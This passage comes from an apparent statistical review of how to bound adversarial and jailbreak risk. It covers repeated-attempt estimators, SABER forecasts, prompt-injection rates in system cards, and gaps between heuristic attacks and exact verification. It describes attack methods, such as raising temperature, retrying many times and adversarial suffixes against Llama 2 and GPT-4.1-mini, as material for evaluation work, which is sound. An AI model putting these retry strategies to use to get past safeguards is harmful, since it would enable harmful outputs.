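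Testing every setting is slow, so Feng and colleagues search for the largest p-value with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which setting to try next. This assumes that the p-value varies smoothly across settings, and the evaluator needs a bound on how sharply it can change to choose a cutoff stricter than 5%. The stricter cutoff is needed because the search returns the average of the p-values it has visited, which is below the largest one if the search visits settings with lower p-values. In a check with 100 settings, the search eventually gave a higher p-value than testing them all. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the higher value must come from random variation or a difference in the settings searched, and it does not show that the search is conservative in general.

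A model over the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a model that passes is safe with 95% probability, as a looser statement in the paper suggests. The method does not control how often a model under the limit fails, and a model just under it will usually fail.

### Comparing the methods

The largest of the separate bounds is hard to improve on as an upper bound on one model's risk under the strongest attack. The other methods are more useful for lower bounds, or when the evaluator has chosen among many models. The percentages in the table are for the invented data, and the bounds are one-sided at 95%.

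| Method | What it bounds | When it is valid | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest separate upper bound | Strongest-attack risk, from above | Any sample size with exact bounds, including ties and near-ties | 48.1% |
| Separate upper bounds at level $1-0.05/M$ | Min-max risk and the selected model's risk, from above | As above | 49.2% if the model is the best of five |
| Near-maximal attacks only | Strongest-attack risk | Large samples; upper bound can fail near ties | 42.7% and 47.8% if A drops out |
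| Numerical derivative | Any directionally differentiable quantity, including min-max risk | Large samples; for a maximum, the lower bound is also safe near ties | Depends on the step size |
| $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap and subsampling | As above | Large samples; can fail near ties | Depends on $m$, with extra noise |
| Multiplier bootstrap | All success rates at once | Large samples, including ties and near-ties | 42.4% and 48.6% |
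| Sample splitting | The selected model's risk and, from above, min-max risk | Any sample size with exact bounds | Margin about 1.4 times that of an unselected model |
| Zoom correction | Suite risk of the selected model and of the best model | Whenever the separate error bounds are valid | Between no correction and a full correction |
| PROSAC | Largest risk over listed attack settings, ordinary errors excluded | Any sample size if it tests every setting; a search needs smoothness | Passes a 10% limit with at most 80 successes in 1,000 |

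## Resampling attempts or attacks instead of inputs

Every interval so far has come from resampling inputs, with one recorded outcome for each attack on each input. But many attacks on language models can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, because the attacker rewords the request at random or the model samples its response. Attackers therefore retry, and an evaluator who imitates them records many attempts per input. The evaluator may then be tempted to resample the attempts as well.

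### Success within k attempts

Let $\theta(X)$ be the probability that a single attempt succeeds on the input $X$. If attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-\theta(X))^k$, so the probability of success within $k$ attempts on a random input is

$$R_k=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-\theta(X))^k\big].$$

$R_1$ is the average success rate. As $k$ grows, $R_k$ rises towards $\Pr(\theta(X)>0)$, the share of inputs that the attack can ever break. For a classifier that always gives the same image the same label, that share cannot exceed adversarial risk. The limit is less useful for a language model. A model that samples each word from its whole vocabulary gives almost any response some tiny probability, so the limit is close to 100% whether or not the model is safe. The evaluator therefore has to specify a number of attempts $k$ that a real attacker could make.

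The average success rate alone is a poor guide to $R_k$. For example, if an attack always works on a fifth of the inputs and never on the rest, its average success rate is 20% and $R_k$ is 20% for every $k$. If it instead works 20% of the time on every input, the average is the same but $R_{49}$ is above 99.99%. In general, $R_k$ lies between $R_1$ and $1-(1-R_1)^k$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the formula for the upper bound but warns that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests that vary in difficulty.

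*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which studies AI models' repeated attempts at problems, expresses the same variation as a correlation. Two attempts at one problem share only its success rate $\theta$, so their covariance is the variance of $\theta$. Attempts on one input therefore form a group, like ten versions of one request.

### Why a resample cannot pass the observed extreme

Estimating what further attempts or attacks would achieve means going beyond the results in hand, and the bootstrap has a long-known weakness there. Horowitz retells an example that Peter Bickel and David Freedman published in 1981. Draw $n$ numbers uniformly between 0 and an unknown upper end, which is really 1, and estimate that end by the largest number drawn. The estimate always falls short, and in large samples $n$ times the shortfall has an exponential distribution with mean 1. A resample includes the largest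 number with probability

$$1-\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^n\to1-\frac1e\approx0.632.$$

So 63% of redrawn estimates equal the original estimate exactly, whereas the original estimate equals the true end with probability zero.

For the maximum of several success rates, the bootstrap failed because of ties, and each rate could err in either direction. Here the maximum is taken over single observations, which can never exceed the end of the range. The percentile interval stops at the largest observation, so it lies below the true endpoint and its coverage is 0%. The basic interval covers the endpoint in 87.5% of large samples. Subsampling is consistent here because a subsample of $m$ includes the largest observation with probability only $m/n$.

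An evaluator could run into the same problem by treating attacks A to D in the invented data as a random sample from a larger population of attacks. Each resample would draw four attacks with replacement and recompute the number of inputs that at least one of them breaks. No resample can contain a fifth attack, so the count never exceeds 480. All four attacks appear in 9.4% of resamples, which is more than the 2.5% needed to put the 97.5th percentile at 480. The interval's upper end is therefore 48.0%, equal to the estimate, even though another attack could raise the count but not lower it.

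The overlap between the attacks is more informative. If the four attacks run in random order, the last one adds only the inputs that no other attack breaks, so on average it adds a quarter of the inputs that exactly one attack breaks. The invented data has at most 45 such inputs, so on average the last attack adds about 11 or fewer, and a fifth attack from the same population should add no more than that. But evaluators rarely draw attacks at random. AutoAttack, for example, combines four attacks chosen because they work in different ways, and a newly invented attack may not resemble any of them.

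### Resampling attempts on one input

If one input has $\theta=0.01$ and receives 100 independent attempts, the true chance of at least one success is $1-0.99^{100}=0.63$. An evaluator who has seen $c$ successes might estimate this chance by redrawing 100 attempts with replacement. A redraw contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-c/100)^{100}$. The table compares this estimate with one that draws without replacement.

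| Successes in 100 attempts | Probability | Estimate with replacement | Estimate without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.95 or higher | 1 |
| Average | | 0.47 | 0.63 |

When attempts are resampled with replacement, the estimate is zero whenever the original attempts contain no success. Runs with two or more successes cannot offset these zeros, because no estimate can exceed 1. The average estimate is 0.47, a quarter below the true value.

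The last column comes from a formula that Dinu and Zeba use for repeated attacks on coding agents. With $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimated chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ recorded attempts that contain no success. Any $k$ attempts picked at random from $n$ independent attempts are also independent, so the estimate is unbiased. For example, one success in 100 attempts gives an estimate of 10% for $k=10$, and the true value at $\theta=0.01$ is 9.6%. When $k=n$, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. This is crude for one input, but averaging it over 1,000 inputs gives a good estimate of $R_{100}$.

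Dinu and Zeba leave the formula undefined when $k$ exceeds $n$, the number of attempts made. No formula based on the success count could be unbiased there for every $\theta$, because the expected value of any such formula is a polynomial in $\theta$ of degree at most $n$, while $1-(1-\theta)^k$ has degree $k$.

Attempts also have to be independent, with the same success probability each time. An attacker who studies each refusal before writing the next message does not meet this condition, and Dinu and Zeba count such a multi-step attack as a single trial with its own budget. A model that always picks its most likely next word should give the same response every time, so 100 repeats amount to one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues still saw slight differences between such repeats, possibly because they ran the model on several processors and used low-precision arithmetic.

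*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that some evaluators stop working on a request after its first success. The number of attempts then depends on the outcomes, so the formula no longer applies. The evaluator can instead record which attempt first succeeded on each request and compute the share of requests with a success by attempt $k$, for any $k$ up to the planned maximum.

To get an interval around $R_k$, the evaluator should compute the estimate for each input and then resample whole inputs along with their attempts. The result is again an average over inputs, and each input's estimate already includes the random variation from its attempts. Redrawing the attempts as well would bias the interval downward. With 1,000 inputs, all with $\theta=0.01$, and 100 attempts on each, the estimate of $R_{100}$ centres on 63.4%, but the values from redrawing both inputs and attempts centre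 on 47%, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 50%.

### Budgets larger than the evaluator's

An input with $\theta=0.001$ survives 100 attempts about 90% of the time, so it usually looks safe, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts breaks it with probability 99.995%. After 100 failed attempts, the exact bound shows only that $\theta$ is below 3.0%, at 95% confidence. Showing that an attacker with $k$ attempts has less than a 5% chance of success takes about $58k$ failed attempts, or 584,000 for $k=10{,}000$.

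Evaluators can say more about a whole population of inputs. If attempts are independent and each input's $\theta$ stays fixed, then for any $k$ larger than $j$,

$$R_j\ \le\ R_k\ \le\ 1-(1-R_j)^{k/j}.$$

$R_k$ equals the upper limit if every input has the same $\theta$, and is lower if $\theta$ varies between inputs. An upper confidence bound on $R_j$ therefore gives one on $R_k$, with no assumption about how $\theta$ varies. If attacks succeed on 20 of 1,000 inputs within 100 attempts, the 95% upper bound on $R_{100}$ is 2.9%, and the resulting bound on $R_{1000}$ is about 25%. If they succeed on 480 inputs, the bound on $R_{1000}$ is above 99%, which is too loose to be useful. A more precise forecast requires knowing how many inputs have a small but positive $\theta$.

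### Repeated sampling on Llama 2

Those inputs explain much of what Chouldechova and colleagues found when they reran the study behind the 89% success rate for 392 responses per prompt. The original study varied the decoding configuration, the settings that control how randomly a model picks its next word, and concluded that some configurations make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 responses from each of 49 configurations for the same 100 harmful requests. They also tested temperature, the main control over randomness, at 1.5 and 2.0, above the original maximum of 1.0.

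On the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time in nearly every configuration, with changes only at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Histograms of the per-request success rate $\theta$ show that a higher temperature lowered $\theta$ for many requests and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled in the average, but the increases mattered more over 49 attempts, because raising $\theta$ from 0 to 2% raises the chance of success from 0 to 63%, while lowering it from 60% to 40% makes almost no difference.

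Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high rates come from combining random decoding with many tries, and that the configuration matters little by itself. The evidence for this is strongest for the 13-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter chat model, single responses also succeeded noticeably more often as the temperature rose.

In a second experiment they repeated 160 unaltered requests from a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. At temperature 2.0, the 7-billion-parameter chat model gave at least one response judged harmful within 50 tries for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak had reached 88%, also with about 50 tries, and many others were below 60%. The judges differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they support the recommendation that anyone who reports success within $k$ attempts for a new jailbreak should first show that it beats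 plain repetition.

Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will flag at least one of 49 harmless responses about 39% of the time, if its errors are independent. An error rate that hardly matters for single responses can therefore account for most of the attack success rate measured over many attempts.

### SABER

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce SABER, a method that forecasts adversarial risk at large sampling budgets. It assumes that $\theta$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A different team developed PROSAC.

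The evaluator makes $n$ attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the counts most likely. The counts then follow a beta-binomial distribution, which allows for the noise in each request's measured rate. The share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is

$$1-R_N=\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}\approx c\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where the constant $c$ equals $\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)/\Gamma(\beta)$ and the gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions.

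Survivors of $N$ attempts are mostly requests with $\theta$ below about $1/N$, and $\alpha$ governs how many of those there are. If $\alpha$ is small, many requests are very hard to break and the surviving share shrinks slowly. (The paper at one point describes a small $\alpha$ as rapid growth in risk, which reverses its own formula.)

The version that performed best in most of the tests starts from the share already broken within $n$ attempts and uses only $\alpha$ to extrapolate:

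$$\hat R_N=1-(1-\hat R_n)\Big(\frac nN\Big)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

One test attacked GPT-4.1-mini with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. The attack succeeded on about 63% of requests within 100 attempts, and $\hat\alpha$ was about 0.16. Ten times as many attempts multiply the share of unbroken requests by $10^{-0.16}=0.69$, which gives a forecast of about 74% broken within 1,000 attempts. The measured figure was 75.2%. The paper's naive baseline inserts each request's measured rate into $1-(1-\hat\theta)^{N}$, which is the same as resampling attempts with replacement, and predicts 63.4%. This is close to the 100-attempt figure because the baseline treats a request with even one success in 100 attempts as almost certain to be broken within 1,000, and a request with none as unbreakable.

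Feng and colleagues ran 12 such tests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges, on 159 harmful requests. They established the true rates with 10,000 attempts per request. When SABER used 100 attempts to forecast the rate at 1,000, its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline, and its largest error was 6 points. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the tests and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to forecast too low, which is unsafe because it understates the risk.

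The tests also show why a ranking of attacks needs to state the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on a single attempt, but more often within 15 attempts. Within 1,000 attempts, with the same judge, the random changes succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

SABER's confidence interval needs more caution than its forecasts. The method computes a standard interval for $\alpha$ and inserts its two ends into the formula above, treating $\hat R_n$ as exact. The paper reports no check of the interval's coverage. If the 159 requests are a sample from a larger population, a rate of 63% has a standard error of 3.8 points. In the ADV-LLM example, this alone adds a margin of about 5 points to the forecast for 1,000 attempts. The average error of 1.66 points does not reflect this uncertainty, because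 the forecasts and the true rates used the same requests. An evaluator could account for the uncertainty by resampling whole requests and refitting $\alpha$ each time.

Resampling would still leave the beta assumption untested. The beta distribution passed a test of fit in 9 of the 12 cases, and the others tended to have too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. A beta distribution also implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests never breaks, so the risk levels off at $1-\pi$, but a finite number of attempts cannot distinguish those requests from very resistant ones. In the ADV-LLM example, the simple formula predicts a risk of about 92% for a million attempts, but the risk stays at 75% if every request that survived 1,000 attempts is unbreakable.

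Adding requests usually improves the estimate of $\alpha$ more than adding attempts on the same requests. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, $\hat\alpha$ was most precise with ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

### Forecasts from extreme value theory

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of sample maxima, to extrapolate from the worst request tested to the worst among the far larger number a model will receive in use. Each request has some probability of drawing out a harmful response. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that this probability exceeds for one request in $n$. Resampling the tested requests cannot produce a value above the largest one observed, so it cannot estimate $Q(n)$ when $n$ is much larger than the number of requests tested.

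The paper assumes that the upper tail follows the Gumbel pattern, one of three shapes that sample maxima can approach in large samples. This gives a straight line between $\log n$ and a transformed version of the probability, which amounts to

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-b}.$$

The forecaster fits the line to the ten largest probabilities in the test and extends it. Suppose that one request in 100 has a harmful-response probability above $10^{-5}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-3}$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies the exponent by 0.6. Three more tenfold increases bring it from $-3$ to $-0.65$, so one request in a million would have a probability above $10^{-0.65}$, or 22%.

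Small errors in the test grow when the line is extended to rarer requests. If the one-in-1,000 level had come out at 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for one in a million would be 38%. Using ten points reduces the effect of such errors somewhat, but the paper warns that its forecasts are sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test. The forecasts also assume that the line stays straight for requests nobody has tried. A rare type of request that works in a new way could lie well above it.

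*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk that at least one of $n$ future requests has a harmful-response probability above a threshold $\tau$. For independent requests, this risk is $1-F(\tau)^n$, where $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests at or below the threshold, estimated from evaluated requests. The paper uses 30% of 7,725 requests (309 questions with 25 paraphrases each) for evaluation and the other 70% to stand in for deployment, and concludes that the estimates can model the risk on unseen requests.

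Counting the requests above $\tau$ directly would bring back the endpoint problem. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation requests exceeds $\tau$, the estimated chance that at least one of 5,400 deployment requests does is zero. But a clean result on 2,300 independent requests is consistent with 0.13% of the population exceeding $\tau$, and at that rate the chance is 99.9%. Paraphrases of one question are also likely to have similar risks, so 2,300 and 5,400 both overstate the number of independent requests.

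### Attempts in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Several recent cards cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives the February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 card's figures for an agent that operates a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column of the table assumes that attempts are independent and have the same success rate in every scenario.

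| Model | One attempt | More attempts | With equal success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |

Success grows far more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if every scenario had the same success rate, so the scenarios probably differ a great deal in difficulty. Even a beta distribution matched to the first two figures for Opus 4.5 overstates the growth, predicting about 85% within 100 attempts. Scenarios that none of the attacks can break would explain the difference, and so would attackers who try their best ideas first. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure for Opus 4.6 falls to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without safeguards.

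According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If attempts are independent, the inequality for larger budgets puts the rate within 100 attempts between 2.0% and 12.6%, before any allowance for sampling error. An attacker who learns from failures could succeed more often. For browser agents, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no successes in 129 scenarios, which gives an exact 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate for scenarios of the same kind and the same number of attempts.

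Some published success rates are per attack instead of per scenario. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That averages 1.4 successes per environment, but the successes could be spread across every environment or concentrated in a few.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 likewise gives an average over attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a 3.77% attack success rate for the Sol version when the instructions are hidden in material that the agent reads. If each scenario had a fixed success rate and attempts were independent, the success rate within 100 attempts could be from 3.8% to 98%. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks,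 up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate per request also leaves a wide range of possible success rates for an attacker who keeps trying. If developers published the number of attempts and successes for each scenario, readers could apply the without-replacement formula for any budget up to the number of attempts made.

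## What resampling cannot see when the attack is heuristic

An input that survives every attack counts as a survivor each time it is redrawn, whether it is safe or the attacks overlooked a perturbation that works. Resampling therefore shows how much the failure rate varies from sample to sample but gives no information about failures that the attacks missed.

### Sampling error and the attack gap

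Write $g=R_{\text{adv}}-R_{\text{suite}}$ for the attack gap and $\hat R$ for the share of sampled inputs that the suite breaks. The error in $\hat R$, as an estimate of adversarial risk, has two parts:

$$\hat R-R_{\text{adv}}=(\hat R-R_{\text{suite}})-g.$$

Robust accuracy measured with heuristic attacks differs from true worst-case accuracy for two reasons. The first is sampling error, which averages zero and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of test inputs. The second is the gap between accuracy under the attacks used and accuracy under the worst possible attack. This gap is never negative, and testing more inputs with the same attacks does not reduce it.

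In the invented data, 520 inputs survived all four attacks. If all 520 are safe, an ideal attacker could break 48% of the sample. If 20 of them have a harmful perturbation that the attacks missed, the figure is 50%, and if all of them do, it is 100%. The table of outcomes is the same in all three cases, so the bootstrap gives the same interval, 44.9% to 51.1%.

One end of that interval is still useful. Suppose $L$ is a valid 95% lower bound on suite risk. Whenever $L$ is at or below suite risk,

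$$L\le R_{\text{suite}}\le R_{\text{adv}},$$

so $L$ is at or below adversarial risk in at least 95% of samples too. A valid lower bound on strongest-attack risk works for the same reason. For the invented model, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that adversarial risk is at least 45.4%.

The same argument does not give an upper bound on adversarial risk, because an upper bound of 50.6% on suite risk is compatible with any adversarial risk up to 100%. To get one, the evaluator would also need an upper bound on the gap between the two risks, which has to come from something other than attacks, such as certificates.

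How badly the two-sided interval does depends on the size of the gap relative to the standard error $s$ of the failure rate. In large samples, a nominal 95% interval contains adversarial risk with probability

$$\Phi(1.96-g/s)-\Phi(-1.96-g/s).$$

The table applies this formula, and its one-sided versions, to a gap of 2 percentage points and a risk near one half.

| Inputs | Gap in standard errors | Two-sided interval | Lower bound | Upper bound |
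|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 76% | 99.8% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 2% | over 99.9% | 1% |

The interval from 100 inputs is so wide that it usually contains both suite risk and adversarial risk, but by 10,000 inputs it has narrowed around suite risk and almost always excludes adversarial risk. Collecting more data therefore makes an evaluator more confident in the wrong value for the model's worst-case risk, even though the interval is correct for suite risk at both sample sizes.

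### Attacks tuned on the test inputs

An interval for suite risk requires attacks chosen before the evaluator saw the test inputs. A lower bound on adversarial risk does not have this requirement, provided that the attacker searches separately for each input. Let $A_i$ equal 1 if input $i$ has at least one harmful allowed perturbation, and let $Y_i$ equal 1 if the evaluator found one. $A_i$ depends only on the model and the input, so $Y_i\le A_i$ however the evaluator searched. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) likewise states that heuristic attacks cannot produce false positives.

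The $A_i$ are independent draws with mean $R_{\text{adv}}$, so a Clopper–Pearson lower bound computed from their total would be valid for adversarial risk. The evaluator does not know this total, but the number of failures found cannot exceed it. The bound rises with the count, so the bound computed from the failures found is no higher and therefore also valid.

If an evaluator writes a fifth attack to defeat the 520 survivors, the lower bound from the new failure rate therefore still holds for adversarial risk. Likewise, the RobustBench model whose robust accuracy other attacks had reduced to 73.10% has an adversarial risk of at least 26.2%, with 95% confidence, even if the researchers tuned those attacks on the 10,000 test images. The argument assumes that the evaluator fixed the allowed perturbations and the definition of failure in advance, and that the model always gives the same output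 for the same input.

The argument does not extend to a single perturbation fitted to the whole test set, like the universal perturbations that *Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes. Each success still proves that the image can be broken, but the estimand is now the highest rate at which any single perturbation breaks new inputs. The fitted perturbation's success rate on the test set can exceed that rate.

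Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 unrelated patterns, each of which would break 30% of inputs in the population. On a test set of 1,000 inputs, the best pattern breaks about 34.7% on average. If the evaluator computes a 95% lower bound as though that pattern had been chosen in advance, the bound is about 32.2%, which is above the true 30%. A weak search has the opposite effect, because it may miss a pattern that breaks more inputs in the population. The evaluator cannot tell which error is larger, so the measured rate cannot serve as an upper or lower bound on the worst-case rate.

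Sample splitting makes the lower bound valid again. The evaluator fits the perturbation on one half of the inputs and measures its success rate on the other half. The bound holds because that perturbation's true success rate cannot exceed the highest attainable rate.

### How accurate the search has to be

Theory about bootstrapping a maximum usually assumes that the evaluator can find the maximum. Let $V$ be the population value, $\hat V$ the exact maximum on the sample, and $\hat V-e_n$ the value that the search returns, where $e_n\ge0$ is the optimisation error. Then

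$$\sqrt n\,(\hat V-e_n-V)=\sqrt n\,(\hat V-V)-\sqrt n\,e_n.$$

The approximate maximum has the same limiting distribution as the exact one if and only if the optimisation error $e_n$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. When it does, and the search in each redraw is equally accurate, a bootstrap that is valid for the exact maximum is also valid for the approximate one.

The redraws give no warning when the condition fails. Writing $e_n^*$ for the optimisation error in a redraw, the redrawn deviation is

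$$\sqrt n\,(\hat V^*-\hat V)-\sqrt n\,(e_n^*-e_n).$$

The two errors are subtracted from each other, so a constant error cancels. If the search always falls short by 5 points, the bootstrap estimates have the right spread but are centred 5 points too low.

For attacks tuned to each input, $e_n$ is the share of sampled inputs that an ideal attacker could break but the suite did not. Its mean is $g$ at every sample size, so a fixed heuristic suite with any gap fails the condition. To meet it, an evaluator would have to search harder on each input as the number of inputs grew.

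In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared attack ensembles of three sizes with the best result from their whole pool of attacks, averaging over different limits on the perturbation. When the limit was on the total change to the image, tripling the queries per image from 4,000 to 12,000 cut the average shortfall from 2.2% to 1.1%. If that pace continued and the failure rate fell with the shortfall, queries per image would have to grow about sixfold for every tenfold increase in images for the failure rate to shrink as fast as the sampling error. When the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, they would have to grow about twelvefold. Even then, the ensemble would only approach the best result in the pool, which itself falls short of the true worst case by an unknown amount.

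Exact search meets the condition trivially, but no known method makes it fast for every network. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a harmful perturbation exists is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. This result concerns the hardest cases and does not give the size of the gap on any particular network.

In practice, an evaluator has one sample and needs the gap to be small relative to the estimate's standard error. A gap of 0.3 standard errors lowers the coverage of a two-sided 95% interval to 94%, which most people would accept. For a risk near one half, that allows a gap of 0.5 percentage points with 1,000 inputs and 0.15 with 10,000. The same gap lowers the coverage of a one-sided 95% upper bound to 91%.

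### Comparisons with exact verification

On small networks, an exact verifier can settle every input, so the gap can be measured directly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) wrote the network as an optimisation problem in which a zero-or-one variable records whether each undecided unit is on or off. Given enough time, the solver either finds a harmful perturbation or proves that none exists. They ran it on the 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set and compared the results with those of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient attack.

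The table shows results for six networks. The first column gives the largest allowed change to a pixel, as a fraction of the full brightness range. The last two columns are calculated from the measured rates. The final column gives the chance that a nominal 95% interval from PGD on 10,000 fresh images would contain the adversarial risk, if the measured rates were the true ones.

| Limit and network | Risk by PGD | Exact risk | Gap in points | Sampling margin | Coverage |
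|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, larger convolutional | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 0.1 | ±0.3 | 89% |
| 0.1, small convolutional | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.3 | ±0.4 | 73% |
| 0.1, fully connected | 9.03% | 9.74% | 0.7 | ±0.6 | 30% |
| 0.2, small convolutional | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.1 | ±0.6 | 3% |
| 0.3, small convolutional | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.1 | ±0.8 | under 0.1% |
| 0.4, small convolutional | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.8 | ±1.0 | under 0.1% |

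The gap was at least 0.3 standard errors on all eleven of the paper's networks, including two for CIFAR-10. The smallest gap would have passed with a sample of 1,000. PGD is a single attack, and a modern suite of attacks would probably miss fewer failures. Still, in the last row PGD missed about a fifth of the failures while the sampling margin was only one point, which is a reason not to take the intervals at face value.

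The misses were not scattered evenly. Let $d^*(X)$ be the size of the smallest harmful perturbation of an input, $d(X)$ the size of the smallest one that the attacks find, and $\varepsilon$ the limit. Then

$$g=\Pr\big(d^*(X)\le\varepsilon<d(X)\big).$$

The attacks miss an input when its smallest harmful perturbation, of size $d^*$, is within the limit but the smallest one they find is not. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD nearly always succeeded when $d^*$ was small and that its success rate fell sharply as $d^*$ approached the limit. They point out that a developer could exploit this by training a network to have as many failures as possible just inside the limit, where PGD is least likely to find them.

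*FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies classifiers against attackers who may change only a few pixels, shows how close a safe image can be to an unsafe one. It includes images that the verifier proves safe for a given number of changed pixels but that an exact solver breaks with one more.

The formula also turns errors in distance into errors in risk. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) took ten MNIST images and tried to turn each into the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases per network. On an ordinary network with a limit on the change to any pixel, their verifier finished 38 of the 90. In those 38, the attack's perturbation was about 12% larger than necessary on average, and in many it was 30% or 40% larger. Restarting the attack from random points helped little, and if the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it tended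 to do badly for others. Because these misses have a common cause, repeating the same attack will not correct most of them.

A varied pool of attacks does better. Marro and Lombardi ran seven heuristic attacks on 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, using nine small networks for each dataset, and compared the smallest distance at which any attack found a failure with the exact distance. The pool overestimated the distance by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. If the true distances are spread evenly between zero and twice the limit, so that adversarial risk is 50%, an overestimate of 2.2% produces a gap of 1.1 points. An overestimate of 4.1% produces a gap of 2.0 points, the same as in the first table, where coverage fell to 2% with 10,000 inputs.

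The true errors may be somewhat larger, because the comparison leaves out the cases in which the solver did not reach a proven optimum (12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10), and these may also be harder for attacks. However, the overestimates were so regular that a straight line from the pool's distances to the exact ones explained about 99% of the variation. Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line as a correction. This could reduce the bias, but an evaluator would need exact distances from a similar network to fit the line, and the correction would come with no guarantee.

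Missed failures can also change which models people keep. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) scores pairs of networks to discard those likely to do badly on unfamiliar inputs. When the scores came from gradient attacks instead of a verifier, they were less precise in various cases, and the selection kept unsuccessful networks that verification had removed.

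Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN, which bounds a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs and splits the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose to decide it. On larger networks, though, verifiers still run out of time on many images, and then we know only a range for the gap.

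That range can be narrow. For one MNIST network, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) proves 76.0% of the images safe and gives an upper bound of 76.5% on robust accuracy. The published rates move in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 images, with at most one undecided. The sampling margin for 200 images is about 6 points, so the gap is harmless at this sample size. For one CIFAR-10 network, however, the figures are 51.5% and 65.0%. Missed failures could account for up to 13.5 points, about twice the sampling margin.

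Part of that range reflects the verifier and the computer it runs on. For the same CIFAR-10 network, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports that its method proved 54.5% of images safe. In the later comparison, the same method proved 51.0%.

If the model is small enough to verify, an evaluator can estimate the gap by running the verifier on a random sample of the survivors. If it found harmful perturbations for 4 out of 100 survivors in the invented data, where 52% of inputs survived, the estimated gap would be 4% of 52%, or 2.1 percentage points. The exact 95% interval for 4 in 100 gives a range of about 0.6 to 5.2 points for the gap, before allowing for error in the share of survivors.

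### Re-evaluations of published defences

For models too large to verify, researchers learn about the gap only from later, stronger attacks. The difference between the failure rates found by an old attack suite and a new one on the same inputs is only a lower bound on the old suite's gap in that sample, because the new suite may have missed failures too.

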